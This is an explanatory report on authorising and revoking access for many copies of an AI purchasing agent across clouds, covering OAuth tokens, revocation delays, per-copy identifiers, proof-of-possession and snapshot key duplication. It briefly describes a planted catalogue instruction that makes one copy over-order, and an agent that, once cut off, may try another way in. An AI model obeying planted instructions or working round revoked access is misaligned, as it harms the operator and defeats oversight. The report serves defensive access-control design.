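# Authorising many copies of an AI agent across clouds, and revoking their access

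## How access systems built for human users work, and what they assume

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or placing an order, and carries them out through other software. The services that receive its requests must decide whether to accept each one, so the agent needs credentials: data, such as a password, token, key or certificate, that proves who is making a request or what they are allowed to do. The agent's operator (the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it) can start one copy or several thousand from the same configuration, and can spread them over data centres that belong to different companies.

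Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that grants and withdraws access. Its main standards date from roughly 2005 to 2015, and their typical user is a person at a browser. Following one such person from her login to the day she loses her job makes it easier to see what changes when an agent is copied.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. A buyer at a manufacturing company authenticates herself by typing her password and a code from her phone. Whether she may then place a large order is a separate question of authorisation. A principal is any person or program to which a system gives permissions and attributes actions. In delegation, one principal lets another act with some of its permissions, as when the buyer lets purchasing software place orders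 for her.

Software often impersonates the user by signing in with her credentials, so the service's log shows only her. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, objects to this practice in a white paper on identity management for AI agents. It recommends tokens that contain two identifiers, one for the person who delegated authority and one for the agent using it.

Current standards for delegating access were shaped by the problems of an older practice, password sharing. Someone who wanted a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site used to give the service her password for the site. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The service had to store the password, usually in readable form, and could reach far more of the account than it needed. The owner also could not revoke one service's access without revoking access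 for all the others, since they all used the same password. This last problem recurs when many copies of an agent share one key.

Three standards replaced password sharing in most workplaces. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is an XML format for sending signed statements about a user from her employer's login server to a service elsewhere. OAuth 2.0 lets an application get limited access to a service without holding the user's password. OpenID Connect, which the OpenID Foundation describes as "a simple identity layer on top of the OAuth 2.0 protocol", lets the application verify who the user is.

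### One employee's login, step by step

The buyer's employer runs an issuer, the server that authenticates principals and gives out credentials. She works in an outside software company's purchasing application, which places orders with a supplier's ordering service. The application and the ordering service are both relying services, which means that they accept credentials from the issuer and decide for themselves whether to allow a request. A trust domain is all the systems whose identities one issuer vouches for. Here the employer's domain has to deal with two others. Federation is the arrangement by which one domain accepts identities from another. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the United States government's standard, defines it as a process in which the relying service authenticates a user without directly verifying her password or device.

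She opens the application, which has no password on file for her and redirects her browser to her employer's issuer. There she enters her password and the code from her phone, neither of which reaches the application. The issuer then asks for her consent on a screen that names the application and the permissions it requests, here to read the supplier's catalogue and to place orders. (In many companies an administrator has already consented for all staff, so this screen does not appear.) The issuer sends her browser back to the application with a short string called the authorisation code. The application sends this code directly to the issuer, with proof of its identity, and receives tokens in return. Hardt explains that this exchange lets the issuer authenticate the application and keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might read it.

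One of the tokens is a signed statement of the buyer's identity. The application verifies it and opens a session, which is its own record linking the browser to the buyer, usually maintained with a cookie. The session belongs to the application, so the issuer has no direct control over it.

The application sends the access token to the supplier with every request. The token grants particular permissions for a limited time. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires. An access token usually comes with a refresh token, which the application sends only to the issuer, to get a new access token when the old one expires. Access tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, last one hour by default, and Entra ID evaluates its policies again before it issues a new one. If the employer changes what the buyer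 is allowed to do, the change takes effect at the next refresh, so the supplier may be relying on a decision up to an hour old.

### What the supplier can check

An access token can contain the authorisation itself or point to a record held by the issuer. This choice determines how soon the supplier can find out that the issuer has withdrawn the authorisation.

A self-contained token is a signed document. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* sets out its fields: the issuer, the service for which the token is valid, the subject (here the buyer), the application, the time of issue, the time of expiry and a unique number. When a request arrives, the supplier checks that the issuer is the expected one, that the token names the supplier's service, that the signature matches a public key the issuer has published, and that the token has not expired, allowing a few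 minutes for differences between clocks. The supplier can do all this without contacting the issuer at the time of the request. According to Bertocci, this approach is particularly common where the issuer and the relying service belong to different organisations, as they do here.

The drawback is that this check cannot detect whether a token has been revoked. A revoked token's signature stays valid, so the relying service accepts the token until it expires. The profile sets no maximum lifetime. Its sample token is valid for about 245 days, no doubt by accident, but a relying service that followed the rules would accept it for that whole period.

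To check a looked-up token, the supplier sends the string to the issuer and waits for a reply. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this exchange. The reply states whether the token is "active", which generally means that this issuer produced it, that it has not expired and that nobody has revoked it. For an inactive token, the reply should contain nothing more, not even the reason. Revocation takes effect at the next lookup, but every request to the supplier causes a second request to the issuer, and an issuer that is down or slow delays the supplier too. Richer therefore allows the supplier to store a reply and reuse it, which reduces the load. While the supplier relies on a stored "active", however, it cannot detect a revocation, just as if it had only checked a signature.

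### What happens when she is dismissed

Suppose the manufacturer dismisses the buyer at noon. Under Microsoft's instructions for this case, the administrator disables her account, revokes her refresh tokens and disables her devices. She then cannot obtain a new token for any application tied to the issuer.

The credentials she already has can keep working. An access token issued at 11:55 works until 12:55 at a supplier that checks only signature and expiry. The application's session may last longer. Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session token that an application has issued, so the session ends when it expires, or when the application receives notice that the account is gone, if it has been set up to respond. The automatic process that sends these notices typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. If her laptop is offline, it cannot receive a command to wipe it, and she keeps whatever files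 are on it. The revocation window is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the last moment at which any relying service still accepts it. For an ordinary dismissal, it is commonly around an hour.

Organisations have tolerated the lag before a revocation takes effect, but Microsoft reports that its customers complained about it. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes, which made its products less reliable without removing the risk. It then built a channel through which the issuer can notify certain services at once that an account has been disabled, so that they can refuse a token that has not yet expired. This is an exception to the statement in *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a playbook from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, that Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays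 of up to 15 minutes. Guest accounts, which belong to people from outside the organisation, are not covered, and a change in group membership can take up to a day to apply.

These figures come from one vendor's description of its own products, so they don't measure the industry as a whole. They show what a very large issuer thinks it can reasonably offer when the user is a person, which is minutes in an emergency and up to a day for routine changes.

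### A thousand copies of a purchasing agent

Suppose the manufacturer now gives the buyer's routine work to an AI agent. The manufacturer chooses a model, writes instructions, connects tools and sets permissions. This configured agent is the deployment. The manufacturer then starts 1,000 copies of it, each a running program with its own context and memory. It runs 500 copies in cloud A, 300 in cloud B and 200 in cloud C, which are competing data-centre businesses. Together the copies are the manufacturer's fleet.

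| Where the copies run | Copies | Tool calls per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 500 | 250 |
| Cloud B | 300 | 150 |
| Cloud C | 200 | 100 |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 500 |

In this invented example, each copy makes one tool call every two seconds, and for simplicity each call is one request to a relying service. The fleet makes 1.8 million requests in the hour that a default access token lasts. If relying services looked up the token on every request, the issuer would have to answer 500 queries a second for this deployment alone.

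Much of the buyer's login has no counterpart here, because no copy has a phone to receive a code and no one is present to use a consent screen. Since 2012, OAuth has offered the client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates as itself and receives a token for its own use. Bertocci specifies that the token's subject field should then identify the application, since there is no person to name. All 1,000 copies could use one such identity, and the supplier would see a single customer ordering at all hours and from three clouds at once. The operator could also rely on workload identity, which gives running software an identity based on evidence about where and how it runs, but this doesn't settle how many identities a fleet should have.

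The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper gives the fullest general account of the mismatch between existing access systems and AI agents. It finds that existing methods suit an agent that works with tools inside a single trust domain while its user waits, but fall short when the agent works unattended, enters another organisation's systems or passes tasks to further agents. Consent is one of the early problems. In one scenario, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds. A person who had to approve each call would soon approve them all without reading. In another, an agent spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment and benefits, far longer than a token tied to a person's login session lasts.

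The paper's reason is that human identities have slow, centrally managed life cycles and traditional software mostly keeps to a predictable scope, while an agent acts at machine speed in several domains with authority delegated by a person. It calls revoking authority that has passed down a chain of agents "largely unsolved".

The paper argues from the design of the standards, with six illustrative scenarios and no measurements. It is persuasive about the boundaries between organisations, because the standards do leave those boundaries to private agreement. However, none of the scenarios depends on there being many copies of the same agent. The paper usually describes one agent with access to many systems, or a chain of different agents, and running many identical copies raises some difficulties that arise in neither case.

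### Eight assumptions

Access systems built for human users work tolerably because their assumptions about those users are true or nearly true. Several of these assumptions already fitted ordinary cloud software poorly. A web shop on two hundred identical servers has long run under one service account with one key, and a nightly batch job processes more records than any clerk. This was manageable because engineers could read the program and know what the account would do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, contrast conventional distributed systems, whose call paths are fixed in code, with agents, which work out their paths as they run, from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

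1. One account is one actor. The supplier's log attributes an order to an account, and for the buyer that is enough to find out who placed it. Clusters of servers behind a shared service account broke this link years ago.

2. A secret has one holder. Her password is in her head and her phone is in her pocket. If someone else has them, something has gone wrong, whereas engineers copy a server's key to other servers on purpose.

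3. The home organisation's decision governs access elsewhere. When the manufacturer disables her account, the application and the supplier are supposed to follow. They do so late even for people, and the manufacturer's instruction now has to take effect across three clouds as well.

4. One account can do only what one person can do. A limit on the size of each order protects the manufacturer partly because she can type only so many orders in a day.

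5. A fault in one account says little about the others. If one buyer turns out to be dishonest, her employer has no particular reason to suspend her colleagues. Copies of an agent have the same model and the same instructions.

6. A delay of minutes is tolerable. In 15 minutes a dismissed buyer might place a few orders out of spite. The fleet makes 450,000 calls.

7. Activity stops when access stops. Once the buyer is out of the system, nothing more happens in her name. Cloud software weakened this with queues and scheduled jobs, and Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans, and that a queued message can outlive the approval behind it.

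8. The actor cannot carry on without the account. The buyer loses her desk and her standing with suppliers along with her login. Disabling an account does not stop a program, which runs until somebody shuts it down. A conventional program without credentials mostly produces error messages, but an agent chooses its next step as it goes, and it may try another way in.

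## What counts as one agent when it runs as many copies

One of the manufacturer's 1,000 purchasing copies orders 10,000 valves when the stock records called for 100. The manufacturer wants to know which agent placed the order so that it can stop that agent from placing another. Its engineers could identify the agent by the language model, the purchasing deployment, the number of the running copy in cloud B, that copy's task, or the permission under which it acted. All five answers can be correct, but they differ in how many log entries they match and in how much of the fleet would stop if the manufacturer revoked access for the agent so identified.

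### Five things an identifier can name

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four types of non-human identity and argues that confusing them leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

Model identity consists of a trained model's weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture and training history. It stays the same until somebody retrains the model. Two companies that run the same weights share a model identity, even if their agents behave very differently. Developers often publish a model card that describes the training data, intended use and test results, but a supplier cannot use the card to verify which model it is dealing with.

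Otsuka and colleagues use "agent identity" to mean the identity of a deployment. Either the operator or an attacker can change the instructions, persona, tools and credentials that define it. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses at this level, because someone can insert new instructions or steal a credential without altering the model.

Workload identity identifies a running process on a particular host and under a particular cloud account, so it can distinguish the copies of one deployment. A workload credential proves that a trusted process sent the request, but does not guarantee what the process will do next.

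A delegated identity is a grant, such as an access token, that can be traced back to a person or organisation with legal standing. Otsuka and colleagues do not consider it a type in the same sense as the others, because any model, agent or process can hold one.

None of the four refers to a single conversation or task. A copy may finish ordering valves and start ordering paint with a fresh context, in the same process and with the same workload identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses this smaller unit as its basic one. It defines an instance as a context window (the text a model has available when it produces its next output) together with the user who began the exchange. Its standard example is a chat session. If the user asks the chatbot to regenerate a reply, that creates a new instance, although the model, process and account stay the same.

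This definition leaves out memory that persists between sessions, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. It fits an unattended agent only if the event that triggered the task, such as a low stock reading, takes the user's place. For the purchasing fleet, the unit is one order from start to finish, which can be called a "session".

### Why Chan and colleagues want to identify instances

Their main reason is that instances of the same system can behave differently. Users give them different instructions, an attacker may hijack one, or one may malfunction. They compare their proposed ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and gives access to that aircraft's maintenance record and to what is known about all 747s. An ID for an AI instance would contain an identifier and some attributes, which might include past incidents, test results for the underlying system,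 or links to other instances.

Links between instance IDs matter when one instance starts others. In one scenario, a user tells an instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many more instances that each target one person. If each new instance's ID points to the original, an investigator who catches one of them can find the instance that started them.

Existing identifiers are too coarse to identify a single copy of an agent. An API token, the key that a program presents to a service, usually identifies a user or a device and can't be used to follow an instance from one service to the next. Accounts separate one user's AI activity from another's, but not two sessions of the same user. Software can put the AI system's name in every request, but an attacker can copy it. Chan and colleagues therefore want IDs that are hard to alter in transit or forge in someone else's name, and they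 want to stop attackers from attaching genuine IDs to their own instances. Preventing that last attack depends on whether a credential can be tied to a single copy.

The paper argues from analogies and scenarios, and accordingly recommends only limited experiments, starting where AI systems move money or contact real people. A service might limit the rate of requests that arrive without an ID, but should still accept them. The paper also lists privacy as a risk. An identifier that follows a session across services lets those services match their records on the person behind it.

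### SPIFFE and the shared name

Cloud engineers faced the naming problem long before AI agents were in use. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, uses identifiers that look like web addresses, with `spiffe://` followed by a trust domain and a path. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments). *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), a draft for that group, defines a more general format that includes SPIFFE's. A service may rely on an identifier only when it arrives in a credential that the service has verified.

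The trust domain's operator decides what the path identifies. Rosomakho and Salowey give examples of paths that identify a role, one numbered instance of that role, and a role combined with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its code. Operators commonly choose the role, so a web shop's 200 identical servers share a name as well as a service account. This works because any of them can handle a customer's request. A permission rule written for the shop in January also covers a server that starts in March.

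Rosomakho and Salowey allow instances to share an identifier when the operator means to treat them as one workload for authentication, authorisation and auditing. Those three purposes seldom conflict for web servers, but they do for the purchasing fleet. If all 1,000 copies have the same permissions, one name is enough for authorisation. But an auditor needs to tell copy 217 from copy 218 if only copy 217 has read a catalogue entry with a planted instruction to multiply every quantity by 100.

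The shared name is still good enough for granting permissions, but not for audit at an outside service. When a web server has a failing disk or an intruder has taken it over, the operator can find it from host names and request numbers in its own logs, without separate identities. The supplier's log is in another company and contains only what came with the request. A faulty copy is also harder to find than a faulty web server, because copies with different tasks and inputs are supposed to behave differently, while a server that behaves unlike its neighbours is probably broken.

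### Six hard cases

Autoscaling is the easiest case. When orders pile up in cloud A, the scheduler, the program that starts and stops copies, adds a 501st. The deployment keeps its name, but the new copy needs its own identifier, which the scheduler should never reuse after it stops the copy. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that reassigning identifiers can confuse audit trails and pass privileges to the wrong party. If the scheduler reused a short name such as `purchasing-17`, the supplier's log would merge the histories of two copies, and a block on the first would also block the second, even if the second had done nothing wrong.

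A copy restored from a snapshot should get a new copy identifier, because the original may still be running and the operator can restore one snapshot many times. A snapshot is a saved image of a running machine's memory, so it includes the agent's context and possibly its identifier and keys. If the original has stopped, the restored copy can continue the session under the old session identifier, but each further restoration needs its own. Suppose the snapshot dates from 10:00, and the original copy placed its order at 10:05 and then crashed. The restored copy has no record of the order and places it again. If the copy identifier has not changed, the supplier's log shows one copy ordering twice, which looks like a fault in the agent. The issuer also has to check the grant again, because the manufacturer may have withdrawn it after 10:00.

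An operator can fork an agent without visibly changing the infrastructure, by duplicating a conversation and letting two branches continue, perhaps to compare two offers. Both branches may run in one process, in which case the workload identifier stays the same. Under Chan and colleagues' rule for regenerated replies, the new branch is a new instance, so it needs a new session identifier linked to the session it came from. The link helps an investigator decide how much to stop, because both branches contain the planted instruction if it arrived before the fork, but only one does if it arrived later. The grant also needs attention, since an approval for one order could now produce two.

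When an operator moves a copy from cloud B to cloud C, it normally starts a process in C with the old context and shuts down the process in B. The copy identifier should change, because workload identity covers the host and the cloud account. Otherwise the log attributes the copy's later actions to the wrong company's data centre, and an order to cut off everything in cloud B may also cut off a copy that has already moved to C. It is equally important that the session identifier stays the same, so that an investigator can trace the copy across the move.

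Several agents can also share one process, for example a purchasing agent and an agent that checks invoices. A workload identifier covers both, so each needs its own deployment identifier and grant. Otherwise, the manufacturer cannot revoke the purchasing agent's access without also revoking the invoice checker's. Even with separate identifiers, the program must keep the agents apart, because code in the same process may be able to reach both sets of credentials. According to the IETF minutes of a WIMSE meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described a related case in which agents start sub-agents and let them use the parent's credentials, so every request to a service appears to come from the parent.

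In the last case, the vendor replaces the model behind the manufacturer's deployment, but the instructions, tools and permissions stay the same. The deployment should keep its name, because permission rules depend on it, but the model identifier has to change and the log has to record the new one. Otherwise, orders from before and after the update look like the work of one agent, and if one version is faulty, nobody can withdraw it alone. The code hash that Rosomakho and Salowey describe would change automatically if it covered the model's weights. But an operator that reaches the model through a vendor's servers has no weights to hash and must trust the vendor to report the version.

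### A layered identifier for the fleet

These cases need several identifiers used together, because no single identifier changes at the right moment in every case. For example, suppose each order takes ten minutes, which is 300 requests at the fleet's rate of one call every two seconds, and 20 buyers each delegate one product line, with 50 copies assigned to each line.

| Level | Value for the valve order | Values in use in one hour | Requests per value in that hour |
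|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the vendor's version label | 1 | 1,800,000 |
| Deployment | `spiffe://maker.example/purchasing` | 1 | 1,800,000 |
| Grant | approval 14, from the valve buyer | 20 | 90,000 |
| Copy | `spiffe://maker.example/9c41e7` | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Session | order `5d20b8` | 6,000 | 300 |

The manufacturer has to search 1.8 million requests if it knows only the deployment's name. The session identifier narrows the search to 300 requests. This puts little load on the issuer, since 6,000 sessions an hour is fewer than two new identifiers a second.

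Rosomakho and Salowey give two reasons not to write all the levels into one long path, with the deployment first and the order last. First, a service must compare the whole identifier and should not treat identifiers that begin with the same words as equivalent unless a policy expressly allows it, so the supplier could not safely write a rule for "purchasing" in general. Second, a descriptive path may show outsiders how the operator has arranged its systems. If the credential has separate fields instead, the supplier can base permissions on the deployment and still log the copy and the session.

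Carleton (2026) develops a scheme of this kind in *Workload Authorization Grant*, for platforms that host many agents for each customer. According to Carleton, such platforms often use one credential for all of a customer's agents because the employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials at the services it will use. As a result, the services cannot tell the agents apart.

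In Carleton's design, an administrator at the customer approves the platform's issuer once. After that, services accept agents they have never seen if this issuer has signed for them. Each agent gets an opaque identifier that never changes and never passes to another agent. Its display name, group and role go in separate fields, so renaming an agent leaves its history intact. The service decides what permissions these fields give the agent. Carleton works at Anthropic but does not speak for the company, and calls the draft exploratory, with most sections still placeholders. The draft's agents have their own configurations and may last for months, which makes them more like small deployments than the manufacturer's short-lived copies. The method would work for copies too, since adding one requires no step at the supplier.

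The lower levels of the table are easier to falsify. An issuer can check which process is requesting a credential, but it usually has to rely on the operator's own software for the number of the order the process is working on. A session identifier helps an honest operator find the bad order, but gives the supplier little protection against a dishonest operator.

### Whether to extend existing standards or start again

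*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing standards can handle most of the authentication and authorisation that agents need. Its six authors come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login provider Okta. The paper defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly exchanges information with a language model and with tools until it reaches a stopping condition. An agent therefore needs what other workloads need, and the paper arranges those needs in layers under the name Agent Identity Management System (AIMS).

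The identifier is the lowest layer. A short-lived credential ties it to a cryptographic key, and a provisioning system issues this credential after checking the software and the environment it runs in. The agent then authenticates itself with the credential and obtains permission through OAuth. If it acts for a user, the access token names both the agent and the user, as the OpenID Foundation recommends. Monitoring is the layer above that, while policy and compliance apply to every layer. The paper rejects fixed API keys because they do not identify the agent and are hard to replace. It also forbids giving the language model access to credentials, so that planted text cannot trick the model into disclosing them.

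Kasselman defended this approach at a June meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). He argued that AI is software, and that people who think everything about it is new tend to invent protocols they do not need. He wanted to find the missing pieces and standardise only those. *Assembly Required*, an article from IDPro, a professional association for digital identity, describes the problem as an "assembly gap", not a lack of standards. The argument is strong for authentication. A supplier checks a signature in the same way whether a language model or a hand-written rule chose the request, and with new protocols, engineers would have to rediscover the weaknesses they have spent two decades removing from the old ones.

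Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems built for humans cannot be relaxed or extended to cover agents. A person has a lasting body that a fingerprint can reliably identify, whereas an agent's weights, instructions and credentials can all change. Even if they don't, the same input can produce different outputs, so a credential that proves what an agent is cannot show what it will do. Agents also have no legal standing of their own. Finally, anyone who has the weights can run many copies, so ensuring that only one copy holds an identity requires tying that identity to hardware.

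Much of this does not apply to AIMS, which starts from workload identity rather than human logins. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production, though only for identity, and fail SAML because it assumes a person is using a browser. The point about unpredictable behaviour also sets a standard that no credential meets, since the human buyer's password never showed what she would order either. Otsuka and colleagues rated AIMS "partial" in April, partly because its security sections were unfinished. The July revision of AIMS has a short security section that mostly refers readers to the advice in other standards.

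Their point about copying is harder to answer, because systems built for people never had to establish how many copies of a user existed. Most organisations have not yet reached the stage where this dispute arises. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treat agents as independent principals and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

There was little official guidance as of April 2026. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the American standards agency NIST, has a project on agent identity. By then it had reportedly published a concept paper with five areas of focus and no instructions for implementation.

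Some members of the WIMSE group doubted that agents are workloads. The July minutes record one request to separate agents from workloads and one refusal of support on the ground that the draft conflated definitions. Another participant asked whether an agent that has only a client name and a secret is a workload. Yaron Sheffer, who favoured the project, wrote in a review that the model suits agents an organisation builds and runs itself much better than those it buys or rents, because it may be unable to verify the latter or control their identities (quoted in Bu, 2026, a reply on the group's mailing list).

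The group nevertheless adopted the draft, and the IETF's record of September 2026 shows a working-group version replacing the text by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption makes the draft a starting point for the group's work, not a standard. The July text, the last before the replacement, requires every agent to have "exactly one" WIMSE identifier but has no explicit rule about copies.

Rosomakho and Salowey's definition allows one identifier to name either a single instance or a whole group, so the requirement leaves the choice to each trust domain. The manufacturer can comply by giving all 1,000 copies one name or by giving each copy its own. If the copies share a name, operators cannot use it to reconstruct the complete course of an agent's task, which is another of the draft's aims, and would need a session identifier instead. If each copy has its own name, the manufacturer has to keep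 a record of names whose copies ran for only a few minutes. Sheffer asked in a review for retired identifiers to remain traceable for audit, but the July text describes only issuing and renewing credentials, not retiring them.

A WIMSE identifier has the same form whether it stands for one copy or the whole fleet. Unless the manufacturer explains its naming policy, the supplier cannot tell how many copies it would shut out by blocking an identifier.

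## Whether a credential can be tied to a single copy

The supplier can block one purchasing copy only if no other copy can present the same credential. Most credential checks test whether the presenter has some secret data, and a duplicate of that data also passes. When the manufacturer duplicates a running agent, it usually duplicates the agent's secrets too.

### How copies come to share a secret

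The simplest way to authorise all 1,000 copies is to put an API key in the configuration they start from. A program can also fork, meaning the operating system creates a second process with the same memory contents, including any credential held there.

Snapshots do this on a larger scale. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) noted that cloud services then saved only a virtual machine's disk, and that also saving its active memory could make new machines start faster. Cloud companies now save both. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes how a service such as AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, can load a program once, save the memory, and restore it for each new copy. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the saved image contains the files on disk and the memory of every process running when the build finished. If the purchasing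 agent fetches a token during the build, every copy restored from the image has that token.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

If the shared secret is a bearer token, every copy sends the supplier the same string, and so would a thief. Their network addresses might differ, but copies in one data centre often share a public address. Agents still usually rely on bearer secrets. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The analysis found that 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% use OAuth.

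Proof of possession is the standard defence against stolen tokens. The presenter must show that it controls a private key as well as the token. *RFC 9449* defines a version for OAuth called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession).

1. The client, here a purchasing copy, creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It asks the issuer for a token and attaches a proof, a short message signed with the private key.
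3. The issuer checks the signature and ties the token to the public key, for example by writing a hash of that key into the token.
4. For each request to the supplier, the copy signs a new proof. This contains the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token.
5. The supplier checks the signature and confirms that the token belongs to the same key.

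The other common method, defined in RFC 8705, uses certificates. The issuer ties the token to the client's certificate, and the client proves it has the certificate's private key when it opens an encrypted connection to the supplier. This protects the whole connection, while a DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request.

A thief who obtains only a token of either kind cannot use it. But copies A and B restored from one snapshot both have the token and the private key, so each can sign valid proofs. The supplier can detect a repeated proof by storing each proof's unique number, but A and B normally choose different numbers, so the supplier has no reason to suspect two signers.

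Someone can present a valid proof without having the key, because the proof may have been signed in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on an office computer and takes them to another machine. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server has recently sent out. The proof then shows that somebody with access to the key signed it recently, but not how many others have access.

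### How two honest copies cancel each other's access

An agent that acts under a person's grant often has a refresh token. A program that authenticates as itself usually does not need one. Many issuers rotate refresh tokens, replacing the token each time the agent uses it. The old token should never appear again, and if it does, two parties have it. Auth0, a login provider, says the issuer cannot know which party is legitimate, so it invalidates the whole token family, meaning every refresh token descended from the original. Ping Identity, another provider, revokes the reused token and all its descendants.

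Suppose copies A and B start at 10:00 from a snapshot that contains refresh token R1 and an access token valid until 11:00.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10:58 | A presents R1 | The issuer gives A a new access token and refresh token R2 |
| 10:59 | B presents R1 | The issuer detects reuse and cancels the family, including R2 |
| 11:00 | B's access token expires | B can no longer order |
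| 11:58 | A's access token expires and A presents R2 | The issuer refuses, and A can no longer order |

Nothing was stolen, and both copies followed the protocol. If 1,000 copies started from this snapshot, the second one to refresh would cut off the whole fleet within about an hour, and the buyer would have to approve the agent again. Tying R1 to a key doesn't help, because every copy can sign with that key.

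Auth0 says the most common cause of false alarms is applications that store old refresh tokens or send nearly simultaneous requests, and it recommends fixing the application. Ping Identity lets administrators set a grace period for network interruptions, during which the old token still works. If B refreshed soon after A, within the grace period, it would be let through, and the manufacturer would have two copies under one credential with no warning.

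The operator should therefore take the snapshot before the agent has any credential, and each copy should obtain its own after it starts. To do that, a new copy must create a key that no other copy has and prove to the issuer what it is without already having a secret.

### Snapshots that repeat random numbers

Programs create keys from random numbers, which they draw from a generator whose internal state is in memory. A snapshot copies that state, so copies restored from it can generate the same key. Ristenpart and Yilek tested this by opening Firefox in a virtual machine, taking a snapshot, and restoring it before visiting each of two web servers. In all three trials, Firefox sent both servers the same secret, from which the connection's encryption keys are derived. Moving the mouse by 100 pixels before visiting a server prevented this, because Firefox used mouse events to refresh its generator,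 but an agent in a data centre has no mouse to provide them.

Their attack on the Apache web server was more damaging, because it recovered the server's private signing key. The server signed messages with a scheme called DSA. Let *x* be the private key, *h* a number computed from the message, *k* a random number chosen for one signature, and *r* a number that depends on *k* but not on the message. The signature consists of *r* and

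*s* = (*h* + *xr*) / *k*,

with all arithmetic modulo a public prime. If a restored server uses the same *k* for two messages, *r* is also the same, and subtracting one signature from the other eliminates *x*:

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂).

With *k* known, *x* = (*s*₁*k* − *h*₁) / *r*. Anyone who has the two messages and their signatures can calculate *x* and impersonate the server.

The same weakness could affect the purchasing fleet. The examples in *RFC 9449* use ECDSA, a related scheme with the same equation. If two copies with the same key and generator state sign different requests, the supplier could calculate their private key, unless their software also derives *k* from the message, as many programs now do. Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a general form of this protection, which mixes the generator's output with the message and the key before use. It added little delay in their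 tests.

Operating systems have since repaired part of the problem. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which Linux's random number generator produced the same bits each time a machine resumed from the same snapshot. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposed two remedies, a way for programs to mark memory for erasure when the machine is suspended and an identifier that lets a machine detect that it has been cloned. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies this identifier as 128 random bits, which the host changes whenever it restores or clones the machine. Donenfeld (2022) wrote the changes that make Linux restart its generator when the identifier changes, and deliberately left notifying applications for later.

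That still left generators inside applications, and identifiers that applications had already created, the same in every clone, as Chalios (2022) described in *#snapsafe* that September. NetBSD, another operating system, advances a counter that applications can watch, according to *acpivmgenid(4)*. Linux's repair also depends on the machine handling a notification from the host. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) calls the mechanism "slightly racy", so a program that resumes quickly may draw a number before the generator restarts. A copy should wait for the restart before it creates its key. Repairing the generator doesn't change a key or token that was already in the snapshot.

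### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

A hardware security module, or the smaller Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many computers, creates a private key and signs with it internally. Software can request a signature but cannot read the key. A snapshot restored on another server therefore lacks the key, and the copy there needs a new credential.

A valid signature then shows which module signed the request, but not which process asked for the signature. If 50 copies run on one server and all can use its module, the supplier sees one key for all of them. Fett and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can run code inside the client can have the module sign requests for as long as the client is online, including requests that the attacker sends from elsewhere. Virtual machines often have a software imitation of a TPM, and if the host copies the imitation's stored state along with the machine,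 it copies the keys too.

### How SPIRE identifies a process that has no secret

SPIRE, widely used software that issues SPIFFE identities, solves the problem of the first credential by getting information about the process from other parties. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs credentials and a small program that runs on every machine. SPIRE calls this program an agent, but this report uses "node agent" to avoid confusion with AI agents. An administrator first registers each identity with a list of selectors, the properties a process must have to receive it, and the remaining steps are automatic.

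1. The node agent establishes which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it fetches a signed identity document from Amazon and passes it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server has Amazon confirm the document and may ask for more details, such as the machine's labels. It then gives the node agent a credential of its own.
3. The node agent uses this credential to download the registrations that apply to its machine. It has the server sign a certificate for each one and stores these in advance.
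4. A purchasing copy starts and asks the node agent for an identity over a local connection, without presenting any secret.
5. The node agent learns the caller's process number from the operating system. It then looks up the process's properties, such as its user account, the path of its program file, or its service account in Kubernetes, a common system for scheduling software on many machines.
6. It compares these with the selectors and returns the matching certificate from its store.

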